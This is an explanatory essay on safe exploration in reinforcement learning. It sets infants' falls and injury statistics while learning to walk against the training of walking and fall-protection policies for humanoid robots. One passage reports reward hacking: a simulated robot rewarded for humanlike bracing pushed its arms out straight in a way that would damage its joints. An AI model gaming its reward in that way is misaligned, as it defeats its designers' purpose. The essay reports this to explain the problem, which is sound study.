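# Infant Walking and Safe Exploration: How a Learner Can Make Many Mistakes Without a Catastrophic One

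## The problem of exploring safely, and why infants bear on it

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learner try actions with uncertain results while preventing unacceptable outcomes during learning. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Infants face a version of this problem when they learn to walk. They also learn by trial and error, and they can be seriously hurt. They fall many times an hour, yet serious injury is rare.

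### A robot learning to walk

*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), which trained two humanoid robots to walk in simulation, illustrates the basic terms of RL. Fifty times a second, the learning program, or *agent*, receives a reading of the robot's *state*: the angles and speeds of its joints, its last action, and motion-sensor readings of acceleration, rotation and the direction of gravity. The agent responds with an *action*, here a target position for each of the twelve leg joints. It then gets a *reward*, a single number that is higher when the robot gathers speed towards a commanded half metre per second and holds it, and lower when the trunk tips or the joint commands change abruptly. A fall subtracts a fixed penalty. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and an *episode* is one attempt, which here lasts at most twelve seconds.

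The agent is looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually written

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for slightly less. Nobody shows the robot how to walk. At first it flails, some of the flailing happens to carry it forward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that those movements become more likely. To find anything better than its current habits the agent must sometimes take actions whose results are uncertain, and this is *exploration*. A common recipe, called ε-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action the rest of the time.

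The simulated robots could walk after about 13 minutes' worth of experience, and each fell about 440 times during training. Bohlinger and Peters reduced the number of falls by stiffening the control of the joints and by training the algorithm on mirror images of the recorded movements as well as the originals; without both measures, the average was over 2,000. In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk. A simulated fall brings only a penalty, since the program restarts the robot, but a real robot needs a reset after every fall, and each fall wears down its hardware.

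### What safe exploration asks for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the problem in terms that researchers still cite. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A bad choice in a video game loses some points, but in the physical world it may "destroy the agent or trap it in states it can't get out of". Exploration methods such as ε-greedy, which sometimes picks an action at random, do nothing to avoid this. More purposeful exploration could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more damage than one that acts at random.

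Engineers often handle this problem by hard-coding rules to avoid known dangers. For example, a learning helicopter can have an override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubted that anyone could list every possible failure of an agent running a power grid. They also pointed out that a little prior knowledge can help a lot. Someone who knows only a little about tigers can tell that buying a book about them is a safer way to learn than buying a tiger.

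A year earlier, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the wider field as learning policies that do well on average in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety limits matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is important because a robot that falls 440 times and then walks without a stumble is safe in deployment but was not safe while learning. They sorted the existing methods into those that change what the agent maximises, for example by scoring a policy on its worst case, and those that change how it explores. They observed that most methods that change the objective are meant to produce a safe policy at the end but allow danger during learning.

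Many algorithms for RL under constraints (limits on cost, kept separate from reward) still respect their limits only once training has converged, according to Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In safe exploration, by contrast, an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must be safe in every episode, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) put it in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

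### Errors that end the learning

A recoverable error sets the learner back but leaves it able to carry on, while a catastrophic error does irreversible harm or ends learning altogether. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car crash, which no amount of excellent driving afterwards can make up for. The same event can be either kind of error, depending on where it happens. Losing balance is recoverable on a carpet but may not be at the top of a staircase, and a robot that tips over can be picked up in a laboratory but not on Mars.

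RL theorists have mostly set catastrophic errors aside by assuming *ergodicity*: from any state, some policy will eventually bring the agent to any other. The agent can then try everything, because it can always return and make up the loss. Moldovan and Abbeel objected in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount. They proposed making ergodicity a requirement, so that the agent explores only with policies that leave it able to return. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), nearly all work on sequential decisions still assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error.

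Trial and error can't handle catastrophes as it handles other mistakes because it works by revision. The agent acts, registers a bad result, and becomes less likely to repeat the action, but after a fatal result it can't act again. García and Fernández pointed out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, so in a high-risk environment it cannot avoid all such states without outside knowledge. Raising the penalty doesn't prevent the first occurrence, since the agent finds out about the penalty by incurring it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) describes penalties as reducing repeated mistakes without preventing them.

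A learner can learn about a catastrophe without suffering it in two ways. It can learn from another learner's destruction, so a fleet of robots that shares its data can learn from a crash that destroys one of them, though the loss is expensive. It can also sometimes infer a catastrophe from milder errors that resemble it. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues rely on this resemblance when they assume that a measure of distance from failure varies smoothly, so that an unvisited state close to known safe ones, and far from failure, is probably safe too. This inference fails where danger begins abruptly. Their ideal is a humanoid that moves around a new environment without falling, much as a hiker crosses unfamiliar country using a general knowledge of how to stay upright.

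Plaut and colleagues use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why a learner needs some such help. An agent has two actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever, and it cannot tell beforehand which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good outcome. In their classification, researchers avoid this problem by assuming that errors are recoverable, by giving the agent prior knowledge, or by letting it call on outside help. Vignola and colleagues rely on prior knowledge, and acknowledge that without it nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their algorithm starts from a rough model of the robot with a known bound on its error, and assumes that at least one policy is safe for every version of the robot within that bound.

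In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a bleaker result about agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour eventually in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out an untried option, so it keeps trying everything. If near-perfect reward forever is not available, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. When that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so constrained that it could not destroy itself if it tried. An agent stuck in a trap can still count as optimal, because optimal here means doing the best possible from its current situation. The proof concerns an extremely ambitious learner over unlimited time, so it does not apply to a robot that settles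 for walking well enough. But it does show that thorough exploration can't be assumed to be safe by itself.

### Small risks, many times over

Suppose each episode carries a chance $p$ of catastrophe, the same every time and independent of the others. The learner survives $n$ episodes with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the risk of catastrophe per episode is $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and the learner practices for $n$ = 100,000 episodes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is $(0.9999)^{100{,}000}$, which is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. About half of such learners would have a catastrophe within the first 7,000 episodes. At twelve seconds an episode, 100,000 episodes take two weeks of continuous running, a plausible amount of practice. To hold the risk over the whole run to 1%, the risk per episode would have to be about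 one in ten million.

Judging each episode separately hides how a small risk of catastrophe builds up. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot; a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points to 80, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed. Adding up expected points over enough trips is sufficient to reveal the problem. Over the same number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. The mistake is to score each trip as though the next one were certain to happen.

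A learner that improves will not have a constant $p$. If episode $i$ carries risk $p_i$, the chance of surviving every episode is the product of the $(1-p_i)$ terms, and over an endless run that product stays above zero only if the risks add up to a finite sum. Falling risk is therefore not enough. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of survival falls to zero, whereas with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it approaches one half. The safety guarantee that Vignola and colleagues prove holds with high probability for all episodes together, as it should, but it limits only the average cost of an episode, which can stay low even if an occasional episode goes very badly.

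A clean record proves less than it seems to. Say a robot has completed $n$ episodes without a catastrophe. The usual way to ask how large $p$ might still be is to find the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, and at that rate the next 100,000 episodes would include at least one catastrophe with 95% probability. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million clean episodes, or more than eleven years at twelve seconds each. This calculation also assumes that the policy stays fixed, but a learner keeps changing its policy, so some of its clean episodes came from policies it no longer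 uses.

### The infant as a test case

Most infants begin to crawl in the second half of their first year. Next they usually cruise, stepping along while holding on to furniture, and they take their first independent steps around their first birthday, though healthy infants differ by several months. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, warn against treating this as a fixed sequence. Infants skip stages or take them out of order, and in some cultures they never crawl, or crawl only after they can walk. Nor do they start walking on one particular day. Observers who check daily see walking come and go for days, weeks or even months. Upbringing also affects the timing. Infants who practice upright stepping for a few minutes a day walk earlier, and infants who are put to sleep on their backs crawl later.

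The comparison with RL depends on infants learning to walk. Adolph and colleagues report that the number of days an infant has been walking predicts walking skill better than age or body dimensions do, which is evidence against the early researchers' view that walking emerges simply as the nervous system matures. They concede that days are a crude measure of practice, but the experiments with stepping practice also suggest that infants learn to walk.

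The infant is a physical learner that can't be reset or replaced. It errs constantly, falling 17 times an hour in free play by Adolph and colleagues' figure, yet it usually survives intact. At that rate it would take about 26 hours of play to fall as many times as one of Bohlinger and Peters's robots did in training. An infant doesn't start from nothing, and engineers may be unable to copy some of what keeps it safe. Its safety may come from its body, the mild consequences of most of its errors, its growing judgement of risky ground, its caregivers, and the surroundings in which it practises. For machines, the counterparts are hardware and controllers that limit the damage of a fall, the penalties and constraints that designers attach to errors, algorithms that estimate danger before the machine acts, human supervisors, and simulators or closed test areas.

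## How often infants fall and how often they are hurt

The figure of 17 falls an hour comes from Karen Adolph's laboratory at New York University. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues filmed 151 infants playing freely for 15 minutes to an hour each. Earlier researchers had mostly coaxed infants along a straight, flat path and repeated any trial in which the infant stopped, swerved or fell, so they had learned very little about falls in ordinary play.

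The researchers filmed 20 experienced crawlers and 116 walkers in a playroom of about 9 by 6 metres, with a couch, a slide, a raised catwalk, several sets of stairs and shelves of toys. They filmed another 15 walkers at home. Caregivers stayed with their infants and were told to behave normally and mind the infants' safety. The researchers counted a fall when an infant lost balance while crawling or walking and dropped to the floor unsupported, so a stumble didn't count if a caregiver caught the infant.

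The walkers, aged 12 to 19 months, averaged 2,368 steps, 701 metres and 17 falls an hour, though they spent only about a third of the time walking. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, scales this up to 14,000 steps and 100 falls in six hours, or half a toddler's waking day. The often-repeated "100 falls a day" is therefore extrapolated from recordings of an hour or less.

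### New walkers, crawlers and practised walkers

Infants who had just begun to walk fell much more often than the average walker. In *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014) report that 12-month-old novice walkers fell 32 times an hour, while experienced crawlers of the same age fell 17 times. But the novice walkers also moved far more. They were in motion 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the crawlers, took 1,456 steps an hour compared with 636, and covered 297 metres compared with 100. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda conclude that when falls are measured relative to movement, the difference "completely disappears".

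That conclusion is a little stronger than 20 infants in each group can support. Walkers averaged 69 steps between falls and crawlers 55, but crawlers moved for longer between falls (1.7 minutes, against 1.2). Neither difference was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one. The adjustment still helps explain why a good crawler would start walking, since walking gets the infant further without more falls per metre. The raw hourly rate matters more for the risk of injury, because every fall is another chance to get hurt, and the new walkers fell nearly twice as often per hour.

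Infants tend to fall less often as they gain walking experience, but the link is weak. The correlation between time since the first steps and falls per hour was −0.33, so experience accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between infants. Cole and Adolph (2023), in *Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World*, attribute this weak link to infants attempting harder things as they improve. New walkers fall because a leg gives way or because turning their head upsets their balance. A few months later, they fall while climbing, spinning or jumping. The paper gives a rate of about 40 falls per hour of movement. Infants move about 30% of the time, so this equals about 12 falls per hour overall, somewhat below the 2012 average.

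To check whether their playroom results held at home, Adolph, Cole and colleagues compared infants they had filmed at home with playroom infants of similar walking experience. They found no difference in steps or falls per hour, which is reassuring, but the comparison included only 15 home recordings and no infant was filmed in both places. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* (Marencakova, Price and colleagues, 2019) used YouTube clips instead. Its ten novices fell 15 times in a combined three and a half minutes, but one infant had eight of those falls and five infants had none. Such short clips, chosen and posted by parents, can't give a reliable hourly rate.

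### Most falls do nothing

Danyang Han and Adolph (2021) made the closest study of how much these falls hurt. They analyzed video of 563 falls by 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months, again during free play in a laboratory. Infants fussed after 4% of the falls, and caregivers showed concern after 8%. Parents reported that a third of the infants had previously had a notable fall, and that 2% had had one that needed medical attention. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) later drew on the study for a set of robot simulations in *Walking and falling*.

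Most falls therefore seem to be harmless, with fewer at each higher level of severity. The percentages for fussing and concern are shares of *falls*, while those for notable falls and medical attention are shares of *infants*. An infant who has fallen thousands of times needs only one fall that requires medical attention to be among the 2%, so the share of falls that require it must be much smaller than 2%.

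Ossmy and colleagues give a slightly different figure, that 3% of infants have fall-related injuries, mainly from large heights such as a balcony or a flight of stairs. The figure comes from older injury research, not from the parents in Han and Adolph's study, so the two numbers measure different things. On milder falls, Ossmy and colleagues agree with the 2021 results that most parents recalled none that left a mark, bruise or cut, or warranted a call to a doctor.

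Two per cent of 138 infants is about three infants. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure from about 0.5% to 6%, and parents' forgetting adds more uncertainty. The surroundings may also have made the filmed falls milder than falls at home. Some laboratories cushion falls more than others. Purdue University, for example, describes a study of falls in 39 infants in a padded play area. At home, infants may pull themselves up on furniture over a hard floor, let go, and hit their heads on the tiles, as one parent described on a forum studied in *Exploring Infant Fall Events Using Online Parenting Discussion Forums* (Cooray, Sun and colleagues, 2022).

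The filmed sample is also too small to show how often rare injuries happen. Even if none of the 563 falls needed treatment, the rule of three would allow a true rate as high as 3 in 563, or about one fall in 190. At that rate, an infant who fell 100 times a day would need treatment about every other day. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the evidence against it has to come from other sources.

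### Where the serious injuries come from

*Unintentional injuries and potential determinants of falls in young children* (Culasso, Porta and colleagues, 2022) reports how often children were hurt in Piccolipiù, a group of children from five Italian cities whom researchers follow from birth (a birth cohort). Parents filled in a questionnaire about injuries when the child was 12 months old and again at 24 months. In the first year 25.8% of the children had at least one injury, and in the second year 36.1% did. Falls from a raised surface such as a bed, table or chair made up 77% of the injuries in the first year and 50% in the second.

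These numbers look much worse than Han and Adolph's, but "injury" here includes many injuries that parents dealt with at home. More than 70% of the falls from raised surfaces led to no treatment. About a fifth led to an emergency department visit, and nearly 1,500 falls led to hospital stays for 17 children, all but one of them in the first year. Parents were with the child in 92% of the first-year falls and 85% of the second-year falls, so an adult's presence was not enough to prevent them.

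The questionnaire had no category for same-level falls, in which a child falls onto the surface they were already standing or walking on. Parents could have reported an injury from such a fall only under "other injuries", which grew from 13.5% of injuries in the first year to 38% in the second. Some of that growth may come from walking, but nobody can tell how much.

Hospital records give a better view of the worst outcomes. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years* (Groß, Schauß and colleagues, 2026) covers 29,574 cases that a trauma department in Vienna treated between 1993 and 2022. Falls caused 78% of them. Surgeons operated in only 228 cases (0.8%), 85 of which were caused by falls. Ten of the roughly 23,000 falls led to bleeding inside the skull. Ruptures of the spleen, liver or aorta occurred only after high-energy events, namely traffic accidents and falls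 from the first through fourth floors of buildings.

The Vienna cases also changed as the children became mobile. Children in their second year accounted for 69% of cases. Head injuries, mostly bruises, declined from 70% of cases in the first year to 32% in the second, while fractures rose from 4% to 8%. Walking may well explain part of this change, but the records don't separate trips from falls off furniture.

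Cooray and colleagues studied 461 falls by infants under 12 months that parents had described on an Australian website. Of these, 59% were from furniture and 20% happened while someone was carrying or supporting the infant, often because the carer tripped, frequently on stairs, or fell asleep holding the baby. Only 6% were same-level falls. Parents tend to write about the falls that frighten them, so these percentages don't measure how common each kind is. Same-level falls are the most common kind, and twelve-month-old crawlers have 17 of them an hour. But in earlier hospital research, the same group found that such falls accounted for under 2% of infants hospitalised for a fall.

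American data mostly agree. *Pediatric falls ages 0–4* (Chaudhary, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) cites official figures showing that falls led to about 1.08 million emergency visits and 22,451 hospitalisations among US children under five in 2010. The study itself covers 1,086 children under five in a Georgia trauma registry, which records patients whose injuries were serious enough for admission or a transfer between hospitals. None of the children died. Of the 326 who were under a year old, 131 had fallen from a caregiver's arms. There were 156 such falls across all ages, and in 28 of them another child was carrying the one who fell. The odds of a severe injury were about two and a half times as high after a fall of 1 to 6 metres as after one of less than a metre. They were 13 times as high after a fall of more than 6 metres, but that estimate is rough because only ten children fell that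 far.

However, same-level falls made up a quarter of the Georgia cases, and the children in them had about twice the odds of a moderate rather than a mild injury compared with children who fell from one level to another. This is more likely to reflect which children the registry leaves out than a greater danger in tripping. It excludes children who came straight to its emergency departments, without a transfer from another hospital, and then went home. Doctors may keep a child in for observation because of the height of a fall, even when the injury is mild, but a child who trips probably has to be visibly hurt to be admitted. Most of these same-level falls also had little to do with learning to walk. The median age was 34 months, and the typical child over one had been running, slipping or tripping. Among children under one, most "same-level" falls were drops from a caregiver's arms.

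### How many falls for each one that needs a doctor

Nobody has followed a group of infants and counted both their harmless falls and their treated ones, so any ratio has to combine separate studies. If an infant falls $r$ times per hour of active play, plays actively for $h$ hours a day, and has been walking for $d$ days, the infant has fallen about $r \times h \times d$ times. If a share $m$ of infants have had one fall that needed medical attention, the number of falls for each treated fall is

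$$N = \frac{r \times h \times d}{m}.$$

Take 17 falls an hour, Jarrett's six active hours a day and Han and Adolph's 2%. Their infants were 13 to 19 months old, so four months of walking is a reasonable middle value. Each infant would then have fallen about 12,000 times, which gives one treated fall in roughly 610,000. The active hours are a guess, since toddlers also spend time in pushchairs, high chairs and car seats, and the other inputs are shaky too. Keeping the 17 falls an hour and changing the rest gives the following:

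| Active hours a day | Months of walking | Infants with a treated fall | Falls per treated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2% | 610,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 2% | 310,000 |
| 8 | 6 | 2% | 1,220,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 6% | 200,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 6% | 51,000 |

The Italian cohort allows a partial check. In their second year, its 2,751 children had 172 falls from raised surfaces that led to an examination, an emergency visit or a hospital stay. At 17 falls an hour for six hours a day, each child would have fallen about 37,000 times that year, which works out to about 600,000 falls across the cohort for each treated one. This is close to the first estimate, but partly by luck, and both estimates assume the same 17 falls an hour and six hours a day. If all 435 "other injuries" were also falls that needed treatment, which is surely too many, there would still be about 170,000 falls for each treated one. The best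 guess seems to be hundreds of thousands, and even the most pessimistic row of the table gives 51,000.

The risk is small per fall but larger per child, since the same 172 treated falls amount to one a year for every 16 toddlers.

The ratio also averages two very different kinds of fall. Warrington, Wright and their team surveyed the parents of 11,644 babies up to six months old, according to the review *Anthropo-Mechanical Cradles*. Babies that age can't walk, and more than half of their 3,357 falls were off a bed or couch. Of all the falls, 14% led to visible injury, and 21, or one in 160, caused a concussion or fracture. Parents surely forget some harmless falls, so the true risk is probably lower. But even if they had forgotten nine out of ten falls, one in 1,600 would have caused a concussion or fracture, still a far higher rate than one fall in 51,000 needing any treatment.

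The overall rate of serious harm therefore depends heavily on how rarely infants fall from a height, and novice walkers do little to prevent these falls themselves. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that when researchers stood novice walkers at the edge of a 90-centimetre drop, the infants walked straight over it in half of the trials, and an experimenter had to catch them.

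## Bodies that can afford to fall: infants and humanoid robots

Infants fall thousands of times on level ground with almost no injuries, partly because they are small. A short, light body releases little energy when it falls. Infants also have reactions that soften the landing, and they land on soft tissue that heals. Most humanoid robots are larger and harder than infants and cannot heal, so engineers have tried substitutes, mainly controllers trained to limit damage when falling and padding that stiffens on impact.

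### Energy and size

A body of mass $m$ whose centre of mass drops by a height $h$ releases energy

$$E = mgh,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Among bodies of the same shape and density, mass grows as the cube of height, and the centre of mass rises in proportion to height, so the energy of a fall grows as the fourth power of height. The area that absorbs the energy grows only as the square. A body twice as tall therefore falls with 16 times the energy and has four times the area to absorb it, which leaves four times as much energy for every square centimetre.

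Padding can make up some of the difference. The average force of an impact is roughly $E/d$, where $d$ is the distance over which the body stops. A larger animal of the same shape has thicker flesh, so $d$ grows too, and the pressure on the landing area rises only in proportion to height. But padding attached to a robot has a fixed thickness, and if $d$ stays the same, pressure rises as the square of height.

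The table compares four bodies, with the centre of mass of each assumed to be at a little over half its standing height. ToddlerBot is a research humanoid a little over half a metre tall. The PM01 is a commercial humanoid 1.38 metres tall, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered in protective pads for *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*.

| Body | Mass | Assumed height of centre of mass | Energy of a fall |
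|---|---|---|---|
| One-year-old infant | 10 kg | 0.42 m | 41 J |
| Adult | 70 kg | 0.95 m | 652 J |
| ToddlerBot | 3.4 kg | 0.30 m | 10 J |
| PM01 humanoid | 42 kg | 0.75 m | 309 J |

These are upper limits for a fall from a standstill, because the centre of mass of a body lying on the floor is some centimetres above it.

The adult's fall releases about 16 times as much energy as the infant's. Exact fourth-power scaling from 75 cm to 170 cm would make it 26 times, but infants are much stockier than adults. An adult shrunk to 75 cm would weigh only 6 kg. Ossmy and colleagues state that an infant's fall generates 18 times less potential energy than it would if the infant were adult-sized and walked at adult speed. Walking speed affects kinetic energy, not potential energy, so their figure presumably includes both. Adding the kinetic energy of an adult walking at 1.3 metres per second and an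 infant walking at 0.5 raises the ratio in the table to about 17.

ToddlerBot's fall releases about a quarter of the infant's energy, while the PM01's releases more than seven times as much. The easiest way to make a robot's falls less damaging is therefore to build a small robot, if its job allows. A 3.4 kg robot is convenient for studying how to walk, but it can't reach a kitchen counter or carry a heavy box.

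One disadvantage of being short is having less time to react to a fall. The time a body takes to topple grows with the square root of its height, so an infant has about a third less time than an adult.

### How infants soften a fall

Ossmy and colleagues report that, in the time they have, infants take quick steps to stay upright, bend their knees and put out their hands. They also grab nearby furniture, which slows the fall even if it doesn't prevent it. Infants mostly land on their hands, legs or buttocks. The head and torso rarely hit the floor, and when they do, another part of the body has already taken some of the impact. Landing on the buttocks also shortens the drop, because a seated infant's centre of mass is still perhaps 20 cm above the floor. Sitting down hard therefore releases only about half the energy given in the table.

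Some of these reactions don't have to be learned by falling. In the parachute reflex, a baby tipped towards the ground throws out its arms. The reflex usually appears before the baby can walk. Ito, Mano and colleagues (2016), in *Extraction and difference quantification of protective motion*, looked for it in the joint movements of 16 infants, whose natural falls they recorded in a laboratory set up like a living room. They identified when the protective reaction began in 12 of them. The other four may have reacted too, because the method detects changes in the pattern of movement and could miss a gradual one.

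It is hard to measure how much each reaction helps, because researchers can't have an infant repeat the same fall with straight knees. *Impact forces in backward falls* instead used computer reconstructions of filmed falls. A fall with straight knees put about five times as much force on the pelvis as one with bent knees, but less on the thigh bones. Bending the knees therefore shifted part of the load to the legs, and it also reduced the impact on the spine and neck. Catching the fall with a hand reduced the forces on the neck, spine and pelvis too. Each comparison is between two individual falls that may have differed in other ways, so the sizes of the effects are only rough.

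*Head biomechanics of video recorded falls involving children in a childcare setting* (Bertocci, Smalley and colleagues, 2022) provides better measurements. It recorded 1,021 falls by 35 children aged one to three, who wore headbands with motion sensors at their childcare centre. The sensors stored data only when the head's acceleration reached 12 g, or twelve times the acceleration due to gravity, which happened in 174 of the falls. The head struck something in only 34 of these harder falls. The highest reading, 50.2 g, came from a 17-month-old who tripped while walking and hit his head on a wooden bookcase. He was unhurt, and the only injury in the 174 falls was another child's cut lip.

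The children fell about once per hour of observation, compared with 17 times an hour in Adolph's playroom. They were older on average, and the researchers watched them during their daily routine, which presumably included much more sitting still. The researchers also used a different definition of a fall, which required an uncontrolled drop of the centre of mass. If the lower rate is typical of older toddlers, then estimates that assume 17 falls an hour for six hours a day overstate how often they fall, and therefore the number of harmless falls for each one that needs a doctor.

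A simple calculation shows how far these children were from falling like planks. Suppose a rigid, uniform plank of length $L$ tips over, pivoting at its foot. Its centre of mass drops by $L/2$, and the energy becomes rotation:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mgL = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}mL^2\omega^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. The top of the plank therefore lands at a speed of $\omega L = \sqrt{3gL}$, or about 5 metres per second for a plank as tall as an average child in the study. In the 174 falls that activated the sensors, the change in the speed of the head had a median of 1.9 metres per second and never exceeded 3.8. The sensors stored only about 60 milliseconds of movement per fall, so these numbers are not quite landing speeds. But they do suggest that the children lost much of their speed before their heads could hit the floor, or kept their heads from falling the whole way.

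Crash-test dummies are another comparison, because they are about the size and shape of a child but can't react to a fall. Bertocci and colleagues report that a dummy representing a one-year-old had average head accelerations of 120 to 132 g when it fell backwards from standing onto wood or concrete. In the 14 recorded falls where a child landed on linoleum over concrete, the readings ranged from 12 to 38 g. The children braced themselves in nine of these falls and only one hit their head. Part of the gap may come from the dummy's aluminium head, which is much stiffer than a child's skull.

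Bertocci and colleagues found no relationship between the height of a fall and the acceleration of the head in falls from 10 cm to 1.2 metres. This does not show that height is harmless, because most of the falls from raised surfaces were onto rubber mulch in a playground with low equipment. Children also hit their heads more often in falls from a raised surface (16 of 47) than in other falls (18 of 127). Bracing seems to work less well from even a modest height.

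### Fat, pliable bone and a heavy head

The rest of the energy goes into the infant's body. A 41-joule fall produces an average force of about 4,100 newtons if the surface and the infant's flesh stop the fall over 1 cm, but only about 1,000 newtons if they stop it over 4 cm. Fat and muscle increase the stopping distance, and Ossmy and colleagues conclude that the remaining energy is rarely enough to break an infant's malleable bones. A flexible skull also lengthens an impact, which lowers the head's peak acceleration.

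The head is still the weak point. It makes up a fifth to a quarter of a one-year-old's height, compared with about an eighth of an adult's, so much of the infant's weight is at the end that falls furthest. In the Vienna records studied by Groß and colleagues, falls that were treated had injured the head about twice as often in the first year as in the second, perhaps partly because young babies can't put out their hands in time.

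Pliable bone can't protect a skull that takes the whole impact on a hard floor. Bertocci and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which Weber dropped the bodies of infants who had died in their first nine months from a height of 82 cm, so that the head struck the surface. All 15 skulls dropped onto stone, carpet or linoleum fractured, compared with one of ten dropped onto foam rubber and four of 25 dropped onto a folded blanket. Living tissue may behave differently, and toddlers' skulls are stronger than those of young babies. Still, the results suggest that infants are safe mainly because their heads rarely land first. The exceptions include infants who pull themselves up on furniture and let go before they have learned how to get down, like those in the forum posts that Cooray and colleagues studied.

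### What a robot should land on

Engineers have copied some of these reactions for humanoids, but the right way to fall depends on what the body is made of. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) compares human and robot bodies before training a fall policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. People brace with their hands, use their knees or pelvis to help break the fall, and protect the head and torso, all of which seems worth imitating. But people are mostly covered in soft tissue that heals, and they can sacrifice an arm or a leg to save the head. A robot's rigid metal absorbs little of the impact, and a broken wrist or knee stops the robot from working until somebody repairs it, so its designers don't want to sacrifice any part.

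When Shi and colleagues directly rewarded the robot for using its arms to brace like a human, it learned to push them out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They then penalised what they wanted to avoid, including contact forces, joints driven into their end stops, and excessive torque. The robot then learned to hold its arms in a triangle that distributes the impact over several joints, and to spread its legs to lower its centre of mass.

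In simulated tests with pushes of 350 to 750 newtons and with failed joint motors, this policy produced lower contact forces than all the alternatives. The ordinary walking policy, which had no training in how to fall, produced higher forces than holding the default pose, so an untrained reaction can be worse than none. The trained policy drove the joints into their end stops slightly harder than the default pose did, because it actively used the joints to resist the fall. Shi and colleagues also transferred the policy to a real G1.

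Their reward treats the torso as a critical part, along with the head and pelvis, because it holds expensive equipment. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a protective fall policy for the same model of robot, but treats the shell of the torso as a good place to land. Both teams may be right for their own purposes, but a robot's protective policy depends on someone's judgement about which parts are fragile, whereas an infant inherits reactions that already fit its body.

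### Predicting the fall and limiting the damage

SafeFall has two parts, a predictor that detects when a fall has become unavoidable and a policy that then takes over from the walking controller. Both run 50 times a second. The predictor is a small neural network with a memory of earlier readings. Its only inputs are the body's tilt and rotation and the joints' positions and speeds.

Meng and colleagues needed many examples of falls to train it. They simulated a walking G1 and disturbed the robot with one to three problems at a time, chosen from sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, control delays and physical properties that differed from those in its training. This produced 81,920 recordings, including successful recoveries as well as falls.

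Labelling them was difficult because losing balance is gradual, and no single instant separates a stumble from a fall. If the robot hits the ground at time $T$, the researchers label everything up to $2T/3$ as safe, including wobbles from which it could have recovered. They label only a short period just before impact as falling and leave everything in between out of the training, so the network doesn't learn from doubtful examples. The paper's text gives this final period as 100 milliseconds, but its results table lists 200 milliseconds for the main result.

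With that 200-millisecond label, the predictor detected falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact and wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states. Lengthening the label to 400 milliseconds increased the average warning to 0.70 seconds but raised false alarms to 0.16%. When the researchers instead labelled everything after $2T/3$ as falling, the average warning grew to 1.22 seconds, but the predictor wrongly flagged 4.1% of stable states.

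Even a 0.06% false-alarm rate may be a problem. At 50 readings a second, a robot takes 180,000 readings an hour, so about 108 would be false, and each could make a stable robot throw itself to the floor. Ordinary walking should cause fewer needless falls than this, because the test recordings were full of deliberate disturbances and false readings probably come in clusters. Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they gently pushed the real robot, but they don't report long periods of normal walking.

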